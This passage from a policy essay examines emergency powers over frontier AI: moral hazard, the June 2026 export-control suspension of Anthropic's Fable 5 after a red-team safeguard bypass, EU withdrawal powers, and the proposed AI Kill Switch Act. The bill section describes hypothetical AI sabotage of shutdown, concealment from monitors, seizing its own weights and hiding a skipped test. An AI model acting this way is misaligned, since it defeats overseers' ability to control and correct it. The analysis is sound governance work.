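# Emergency backstops for frontier AI: who may cut, guarantee or rescue access to compute and models, and the problem of moral hazard

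## What a backstop for frontier AI is, and why a rescue can invite risk

A backstop is a power or resource that an institution holds in reserve in case ordinary safeguards or markets fail. Deposit insurance is a backstop for bank customers, and a national oil stock is one for drivers and refineries. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, and frontier developers are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The institution that holds a backstop for frontier AI is usually a government. It might step in if a developer doesn't stop a model that is behaving dangerously, if a hospital loses access to a model it relies on, or if a developer runs out of money.

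The case for holding such powers starts from dependence on AI. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), describes AI as becoming essential to the energy grid, transport and communications. Data centres in turn need power, water and telecommunications. A handful of cloud companies already hold much of the underlying computing capacity. *Load-Bearing* also predicts that AI will gradually displace staff, which would leave fewer people able to intervene when a system fails.

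### Who controls what, from the chip to the user

A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. Specialised chips use the weights to turn a request into an answer, and the processing capacity they provide is usually called "compute". Five kinds of company stand between the chip and the user, and one company may fill several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres, rents out cloud computing and trains models.

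| Who | What it controls | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The design and sale of processors | Future deliveries, but ordinarily nothing it has already sold |
| Data-centre operator | The building, its power and its cooling | The whole facility |
| Cloud provider | Rented machines, customer accounts and network connections | One customer's account or connection |
| Developer | The weights, and the servers that answer requests | A model that it hosts, for one customer or for all |
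| Deployer | A product that uses the model | That product, but not the model beneath it |

Brackett (2026), in the Atlantic Council brief *Supply chain*, counts chips, networking, software, computing resources, data and models as the core of the AI supply chain, and notes that each depends on something outside it.

Model access, the ability to use a model, takes two main forms. The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can withdraw the model by refusing those requests. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government order, according to InvestorPlace's *The Bearish AI Headline That's Actually the Most Bullish Signal* (2026). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Its developer can stop publishing the weights, but copies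 already downloaded keep working. Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, lists downloadable models among the obstacles that AI companies see to a general shutdown.

Some cases fall in between. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, describes a hypothetical developer that licenses closed weights to a mid-sized firm, which adapts the model and runs it on leased machines. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no way to switch the adapted model off. The machines may also be hard to find. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train one.

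For users, though, having the weights is an advantage. If a developer goes bankrupt and its servers stop, a hospital that rents access loses the model, while one with its own copy of the weights and the machines to run them can keep using it. Releasing weights therefore weakens any power to stop a model, but it also reduces the need for a power to keep the model available.

### Three kinds of backstop

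A stop power is the authority to limit, suspend or shut down a model or the compute it runs on. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Nathaniel Moran and Ted Lieu, would require companies to be able to throttle their models and would let top federal officials order a shutdown, according to Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act on AI* (2026). No committee had voted on the bill when the article appeared in August 2026.

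Every such power needs a trigger, the condition that must hold before an official may use it. Many US state emergency laws have loose triggers. They cover almost any man-made event that threatens life or property, and some then let a governor commandeer private property. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, the Cato Institute wants legislators to define an objective trigger before an AI emergency comes.

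Having the authority to shut down a model does not guarantee the ability to do it. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Harvard Kennedy School, told Mother Jones that he knew of no public sign that AI companies rehearse shutting down their models. Expertise and legal authority can also belong to different bodies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models but cannot order a developer to withdraw one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls on sensitive technology. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes that CAISI and the bureau jointly receive and assess reports of AI dangers, but concedes that neither can currently compel a company to file one.

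A supply power is the authority to guarantee or redirect compute or model access in an emergency. In 2021, the White House science office proposed something similar, a National Strategic Computing Reserve in which a coalition of computer owners would be ready to lend capacity in times of national need. Van Roo (2024), in *Building America's A.I. arsenal*, compares it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. But stored oil sits unused until it is needed, whereas Van Roo would have the computers serve research in ordinary times and switch to national priorities in a crisis, which would interrupt some of that research. Keeping spare capacity would avoid the interruption but cost more. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for more data centres to provide spare capacity, which would require more electricity generation and faster permits.

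A financial rescue uses public money, guarantees or ownership to keep a failing developer or its services going. In the simplest case, a government promises to repay a developer's lenders if the developer cannot.

In public debate, people use "backstop" for all these powers. Colgan and colleagues mean a way to stop a model when they call cutting grid electricity "at best a weak backstop". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) uses the word for financial support. It concerns a remark by OpenAI's finance chief, who then said the word had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Van Roo uses "reserve" for the supply side, though the function is the same. An official who rules out an AI backstop may therefore have ruled out a loan guarantee but left open both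 emergency shutdowns and emergency computing.

"Rescue" on its own is broader than financial rescue and covers any public intervention that spares a developer part of the cost of its own failure, whether by containing the harm, compensating the victims or paying the debts. If a government shuts down an escaped model at public expense, the developer receives no money but may owe far less in damages, and to that extent the shutdown is a rescue. Resolution is the orderly closure or transfer of a failing firm, in which essential services continue and the owners bear losses.

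### Why protection can weaken care

Economists use the term "moral hazard" for taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. For example, a man burning leaves beside a row of wooden houses on a windy day may go in to lunch before the fire is out if his insurance pays for any damage. His insurer can discourage this by charging him more, making him pay the first part of any claim, or refusing to cover unattended fires.

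Now suppose he has no insurance but expects the government to rehouse the neighbours, as it did after the last fire. He is just as careless, but nobody has collected a premium from him or set conditions. This is charity hazard, the moral hazard that comes from expecting government help that one has not contracted or paid for.

Suppose, finally, that no help is coming but his savings would replace only one roof. A court can take no more than those savings, so liability deters him no more from burning down ten houses than from burning down one. He is judgment-proof, meaning that he would owe more for the harm than his assets can pay.

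A large company can be judgment-proof too, though only for a very large accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of environmental liability that find strong evidence of the effect. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, which may bias his recommendations of insurance, but his definitions are standard. He also reports that because the owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its present assets, a firm threatened mainly by a ruinous accident may take more care than its assets alone would suggest, while a firm threatened mainly by weak profits may take less. This suggests that a rescue that leaves the owners in place removes some of their reason for caution, while a resolution that wipes them out preserves it.

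A government could try promising not to help, as David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, did in November 2025. According to Tangermann's *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*, Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI and that "If one fails, others will take its place". Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, likewise sees no parallel between banks and technology companies, since failure is normal in Silicon Valley. Their view is plausible for an ordinary business failure, because customers can move to a rival.

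Trout has the stronger argument about catastrophes. He argues that the state is in practice society's insurer of last resort and cannot credibly commit to refusing relief to disaster victims or letting a critical sector collapse. Even if a government promised in advance not to help, it could break that promise once disaster struck. Senator Elizabeth Warren went further in a November 2025 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, warning of a deliberate strategy in which a company ties itself so closely to the government and the economy that the government has to support it with public money. It is hard to establish whether any developer has such a plan, but moral hazard arises even without one if lenders who expect a guarantee charge a little less for risky loans.

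A backstop can limit a disaster, but it may also make one more likely. A developer that counts on officials to catch a dangerous model may test it less before release, and a utility that counts on emergency compute may not pay for a fallback. These effects could be large or negligible, and even large ones would have to be weighed against the harm the backstop prevents.

How much a backstop encourages risk-taking depends on its terms. Trout discusses two US programmes in which the government backs private insurers, one for terrorism and one for nuclear accidents. Both charged essentially the same fee whatever the risk, and there is evidence that the terrorism programme made insurers less careful. But both also led private insurers to carry more of the risk themselves, because the government's share had become explicit and predictable.

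### Bagehot's rule

Central banks have worked on this problem for longer than anyone else. An ordinary bank must repay its depositors on demand but has lent most of their money out for months or years. If the depositors all withdraw at once, even a sound bank runs out of cash. It is then illiquid (short of cash) but not insolvent (owing more than it owns). A lender of last resort is a central bank that lends to sound banks in such a panic. Thomas Humphrey wrote for the Richmond Fed that, ideally, announcing that it stands ready to lend would be enough to calm people, and no lending would be needed.

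Walter Bagehot, editor of *The Economist*, set out the classic version of the policy in *Lombard Street* in 1873. Economists now condense it to "lend freely, against good collateral, at a penalty rate". Collateral is the assets that a borrower pledges and forfeits if it does not repay. The high rate protects the reserve by deterring borrowers who only want to feel safe. Lending freely matters because refusal spreads alarm. Bagehot wrote that if one merchant with good security is turned away, the whole market hears of it within half an hour. Refusing bad security does not cause such alarm, because unsound firms are few.

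Bagehot's evidence was the panic of 1825. The Bank of England at first protected its reserve by lending as little as it could, and credit almost ceased. It then lent by every means it could find, and Bagehot attributed the recovery to this change. He still faulted the Bank for never saying in advance what security it would accept, because the uncertainty added to the fear.

Thomson Hankey, one of the Bank's directors, objected that well-run banks could do without a central bank and badly run ones did not deserve its help, according to Mises Wire, a free-market commentary site. Mehrling finds the same division among economists today, between those who value the rule for stability and those who fear moral hazard. The penalty rate and the collateral requirement partly answer Hankey's objection, because the rate makes help expensive and the requirement excludes firms that have nothing sound to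 pledge.

### Where the comparison with banks holds, and where it breaks

Frontier developers resemble banks because others depend on them and their failures spread. Bagehot described a chain of dealers in which the first cannot pay the second, who therefore cannot pay the third. The links among AI companies are technical. Mehta lists shared base models, overlapping training data, and common cloud providers and software tools. A jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, may work on several companies' systems before any of them has finished investigating. Nobody can yet say how strong these links are. Mehta notes that regulators needed decades of bank reporting before they could measure the strength of such links in finance.

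The comparison with bank rescues does not extend to the remedy. A bank run is a shortage of cash, which a central bank can supply, but more money or chips would only let a dangerous model run on a larger scale. Mehta makes this point about a misaligned system, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. Once such a system has spread, there is no equivalent to flooding the market with money, so precautions taken beforehand matter more.

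Bagehot's conditions do not transfer easily either. Good collateral has a market value in ordinary times, but there is no balance sheet for a model's capabilities and, as Mehta observes, no market in which trading partners continuously reprice a developer's risk. AI capabilities change within weeks or months, while credit cycles run for years, so a supervisor has less time to tell a sound developer from an unsound one. A penalty rate would also be harder to charge. A bank accepts the rate when it applies for a loan, but a developer does not apply to have its model shut down, so the government would have to collect afterwards, perhaps from a firm that cannot pay.

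The rule fits better where the problem is a shortage. A developer with sound finances that cannot renew its loans during a credit freeze is much like an illiquid bank, and spare capacity can make up for a data centre that has lost power. But the powers to cut off and to rescue can also conflict. In a financial panic, a central bank only has to lend, whereas a government that finds a dangerous model running in the electricity grid may have to cut the model off and find the grid's operators a replacement the same day.

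## Stopping a model under existing law: the Fable 5 order of June 2026

No US statute expressly lets an official order an AI model off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department got the same result with a letter under export-control law, and the public could not use Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, for nineteen days. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

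### Three days from release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that appear to seek help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have had something close to Mythos.

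Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reported that officials learned of Amazon's report and had the National Security Agency (NSA) review it. In three calls with about six senior officials, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow and no serious threat, but the officials disagreed.

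At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The company reportedly had about 90 minutes to comply. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) repeats that figure. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

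The order thus cut off millions of Americans whom it did not cover. Businesses whose software connected to Claude and automatically used the latest model had a particular problem. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find and reroute every such connection, and to check that the replacement met their own rules before switching.

Officials may have wanted a general shutdown all along. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models altogether. It cites an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its defences. That reading is plausible because a jailbreak that exposes dangerous hacking skills would help American criminals as much as foreign ones.

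### How dangerous was it?

Neither side disputes that Fable 5 found the vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws the company had seen were minor and already known. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

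Anthropic says it had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests along with the harmful ones, as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique bypassed the block only for requests within that margin. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, would be far more serious. No tester had found one for Fable 5, although the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms had together spent thousands of hours trying before the launch.

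Officials never published their technical case, and press reports gave different reasons for the order. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick's letter raised the concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person in reporting a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. If the group did have access, the government had a better reason to act than the Amazon report, but fixing Fable's classifiers would not have addressed it.

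Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, led an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the order. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* gives 54 signatories at publication, and SC Media reported more than 100 within days. The signatories agreed that the models were good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but said that other tools were too. They know the subject well, though many of them use or sell such tools.

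The only detailed public evidence on the danger therefore comes from Anthropic, which wanted to offer Fable 5 again. The evidence is still fairly persuasive about the Amazon technique, since a bypass adds little risk if an attacker can get the same help from another model without one. It is less reassuring about bypasses that might be found later. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. An official who knew that the same model sat behind Fable's safeguards could reasonably take a small breach as a warning.

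Acting on such a warning is a problem because every strong model would eventually prompt one. Anthropic suspects that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and said that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. The officials had no agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The measure would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion.

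### The terms of restoration

Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners were US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed blocked until Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and it returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

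In a letter seen by Bloomberg, Lutnick set out what Anthropic had promised. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic pledged to deter and address security risks and agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. According to an analysis by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Anthropic also agreed to report malicious activity and to limit Mythos 5 to approved US organisations.

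Anthropic's own list is more specific. Government evaluators are to get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. The company will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and give them staff time and a large amount of compute for testing. It also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did think that of the old safeguards, the case for the shutdown looks weaker, but this is Anthropic's account of their view, not CAISI's.

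Some of these promises extend testing that Anthropic already allowed, but a company whose best product is off sale has little bargaining power, and outsiders cannot tell which promises bind it. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. Another developer that wanted to avoid the same treatment would have no published text to follow.

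### How export law reached a hosted model

Commerce's export-control bureau administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Ordinarily it publishes a list of sensitive goods, software and technology, and a company needs a licence to send a listed item to certain destinations. The bureau can also privately tell a single company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Such a letter needs no public rule and can take effect at once, which makes it attractive in an emergency.

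Lutnick's letter was of this kind and cited two grounds. The first was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both grounds assume that something is being exported, which is far from obvious for a hosted model. Suppose a Canadian engineer working in Ohio asks Fable 5 to fix a bug. No file leaves the country, but the regulations also cover "deemed exports". A company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. Giving the engineer the model's weights would probably count. She only sends a question and receives text,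 but in its letter Commerce treated such an exchange as a release of the model too.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best argument for that position, which is based on distillation. A rival can extract some of a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. On that view, access to a model gives away part of its technology.

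The regulations treat a similar problem in ordinary software differently. They exclude object code, the translated version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to something like the source code that programmers write. The bureau also said in a 2016 rule that technology is not released merely because someone could potentially access it. The *Review*'s essay argues that if the possibility of laborious extraction does not make sharing object code a deemed export, it should not make sharing a chatbot's answers one either.

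Mayer Brown adds that the bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The cloud industry has relied on those opinions, and they were still on the bureau's website after the order. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the bureau power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that the bureau lacks that power now. The bill is some evidence of this but not proof, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

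Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if someone needs them to develop an item that the regulations already cover. This would avoid the problem of release, because every answer plainly reaches the user. But Commerce put its licence requirement on the models as a whole and did not identify any such item, so the theory would support a much narrower order than the one Lutnick sent.

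Even if access is an export, the order was far broader than the grounds for it. The military-intelligence regulation names particular countries, but Lutnick restricted access for foreign nationals of every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of diversion some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement based on that fear unprecedented. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), House members asked Commerce for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for identifying an emerging technology.

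Other statutes are no better suited to stopping a model. Sanctions law can restrict cloud services, as the Treasury's Russia sanctions do, but Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Defense Production Act mainly helps the government secure supplies rather than cut them off.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing, among other things, that it exceeded Commerce's authority. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the court may no longer have an order to rule on.

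The legal doubts did not delay the shutdown. Anthropic thought the order unjustified but obeyed it the same evening. Companies facing penalties for illegal exports generally obey such orders, so the government can stop a hosted model for weeks, though not an open-weight one, whether or not a judge would eventually uphold the order.

The order also worked as a general shutdown only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to identify which of their staff are foreign nationals and which systems those staff can access, and developers have an obvious reason to build similar checks for their users. Once they do, the same order would leave a dangerous model available to citizens and permanent residents in the United States.

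### The last-resort defence

The administration says it turned to export controls only after persuasion failed. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Fortune (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision. David Sacks, by then no longer Trump's AI adviser, said Amodei had refused the government's request and officials had issued the order reluctantly. He denied that the order was linked to an earlier quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

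Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter did not explain the specific concern. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because officials could have spent hours asking for cooperation and then allowed 90 minutes to comply.

If the account of the calls is accurate, the charge that officials began with compulsion is wrong, but a complete cut-off may still have been unnecessary. The published accounts describe a request followed directly by an order, and mention no written finding or deadline for repairing the classifiers. A repaired classifier later helped end the episode. An official could reply that Anthropic moved quickly because its models were offline, and nobody knows how fast it would have moved otherwise.

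Transformer says it is hard to tell whether the motive was safety or dislike of the company, given the earlier quarrel. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, raises the same suspicion but concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Without published evidence or criteria, the public cannot tell a justified emergency order from a vindictive one.

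### Pressure without an order

The Pentagon turned to a different power in its dispute with Anthropic. The company had tried to prevent its models from being used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted them for all lawful purposes. When contract talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in March 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. This procurement measure can deprive a developer of government business and deter contractors from working with it, but it does not stop the public from using its models.

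Anthropic sued, and Mondaq's *License To Model* expected a resolution in late summer or autumn. In August, Conner described the administration as still fighting for the designation in the federal courts. Trump had said in June, after a G7 meeting, that Anthropic was no longer a national-security threat. Commerce kept an agreement with Anthropic to test the company's models before release.

The government was also preparing a voluntary scheme. Trump had put off an earlier version, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The executive order he signed on 2 June directed agencies to design, by 1 August, a framework under which developers could show the government their most advanced models before release. The NSA would run classified tests to decide which models the framework covered. The order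 stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

OpenAI then limited the release of a model without being ordered to. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. OpenAI added that it did not think such a process should become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

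Conner calls the result de facto licensing. He argues that a developer that has watched Anthropic lose its best product will treat the next request as a command, even though no single step amounts to a licensing system. The government in effect decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare on 13 October, that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

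The scheme's design adds to the pressure. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, in the newsletter hightechir, points out that a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by taking part, because the test is classified. The government also helps choose the partners who get early access, so taking part can bring a commercial advantage.

Two models in one month are limited evidence of a system, and OpenAI had its own reasons to stay on good terms with a large customer. A developer willing to sue might also find that the threat behind the requests has a weak legal basis. But "licensing" is, if anything, too generous a term, because a real licensing law would tell applicants what they had to prove and where they could appeal.

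### The European procedure

The European Union has put such a power into statute. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers copies or services that customers already have.

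The AI Office, part of the Commission, normally starts by gathering information, and can demand documents under Article 91. If those are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists may prompt such an investigation. The Office may then open a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter. The provider is entitled to reasons for any measure and, except in urgent cases, to a hearing before it takes effect.

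The Act uses the word "request", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine gives most companies a strong incentive to comply, but it does not itself switch off a server.

This procedure gives a developer far more protection than Lutnick's letter did, but would probably take longer. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, contrasts Europe's published legal basis with America's classified threshold. It also reports that developers hesitate to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, so a power to punish can make it harder to learn about the danger. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August, so it is too early to tell how quickly it would act in an emergency.

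The two powers also differ in reach. The Commission can remove a model from the European market, but Americans could still use it. Commerce gave its order to the company that runs the servers, so Europeans lost Fable 5 on the same evening as everyone else. At the G7 meeting, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, American AI companies would be harmed, as would the economies that depend on them.

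His warning matters for any future stop power because each customer that leaves American providers slightly reduces how much of the world's AI an American order can reach. National Law Review describes the leading Chinese models as cheaper, downloadable and not subject to an American shutoff, though they carry legal risks of their own. RUSI expects more countries to turn to open-weight models if Washington keeps restricting hosted ones.

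### The Atlantic Council's three reforms

The Atlantic Council's analysis accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but proposes changes to how it does so. Commerce would first publish its criteria, and Congress would then write them into law. The criteria would have to name the capabilities that trigger a review, distinguish a flaw that a developer can patch from a national-security emergency, set a notice period and provide an appeal. Some technical details could stay classified, but the criteria would have to be public so that companies could plan around them.

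The second change would define each agency's job by statute. CAISI would assess models, Commerce's export-control bureau could restrict a model only if CAISI issued a written finding, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would supply information about threats. According to the analysis, though, CAISI is short of money and has no confirmed director. Companies may also stop sharing information if their disclosures can lead to an order against them, so under the proposal the threshold for a review would not depend on what they volunteer.

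Under the third, the government could suspend a widely used model only after making a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". The commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers would receive the finding within 48 hours. The suspension would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

Under these rules, the required finding might have prevented the Fable 5 order, since Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. The expiry date would have made no difference, because the controls ended after 18 days anyway.

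That is also the proposal's main weakness. The best time to stop a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in a power grid is before anyone uses it that way, when there is no ongoing harm to show. A notice period raises a similar problem if an attacker can use the model before the order takes effect. A test of imminent and serious danger, supported by written evidence, would let officials act earlier and still give a court evidence to review. Congress would have to choose the wording, and could start from bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act.

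## Writing a shutdown power: triggers, orders and appeals

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) an express power to shut down an AI model. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Lieu argues that in the Fable 5 case Washington had to improvise with a trade law that had no risk thresholds and offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. The bill provides for intermediate steps, but its trigger is narrower than its sponsors describe and would probably not have covered Fable 5.

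### Which models and companies the bill covers

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. The bill covers a company that runs such a system or builds it into another one, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the total. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

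The revenue test is ambiguous. If "such technology" means the particular model, the law never covers a new model in its first year, because the model earned nothing the year before. Fable 5, for example, had no revenue in 2025. The drafters more likely meant all of a company's large models together, which would cover the established developers. Even then, the law would not cover a start-up with one very capable model and few customers.

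The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after, taking account of what models can do and how developers release their weights. The Secretary could close gaps this way, but could also extend the power to many more companies without a vote in Congress.

### Four kinds of incident

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

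- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions, or getting hold of its own weights, without permission.

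None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, or during "other structured testing".

The requirement of deaths or damage applies only to unintended conduct, so officials could sometimes act before a disaster. A model that hid from its monitors would be enough. Read literally, concealment also covers trivial cases, such as a coding assistant that skips a test and keeps this out of a log its developer monitors. An order must be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out a national shutdown over a skipped test, but the company could still face an order of some kind.

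The list covers little of the harm people could do by misusing a model that works as designed. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the theft would not itself be a covered incident, because the bill mentions only a system that obtains its own weights.

### What DHS could order

The Secretary would act through the director of DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. An order could require the company to stop running the model, end all user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, or shut the system down. Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to do each of these.

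When DHS writes that requirement, it must also consider gentler measures, such as slowing the model down, limiting its compute, disabling one capability, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. With such options, officials could have asked Anthropic to disable only Fable 5's work on software vulnerabilities. But DHS doesn't have to include these measures in the rule. If it left them out, companies might have no way to carry out a partial order beyond suspending accounts.

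A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of what the system did), tell users as far as practicable how the order may affect them, and confirm to DHS that it has complied. DHS must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review and report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline for the report.

The House bill's duty to preserve evidence goes beyond current state law. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. However, the bill's duty begins only with an order, and a company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. A developer that routinely overwrites its logs could unintentionally destroy the evidence DHS would need to decide whether to issue an order.

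The bill doesn't require DHS to give a developer reasons for an order, so the developer could learn as little as Anthropic did from Commerce's letter. An order would last until DHS lifted it or a court overturned it, whereas the Atlantic Council's suspensions would expire after 30 days.

### Appeals and fines

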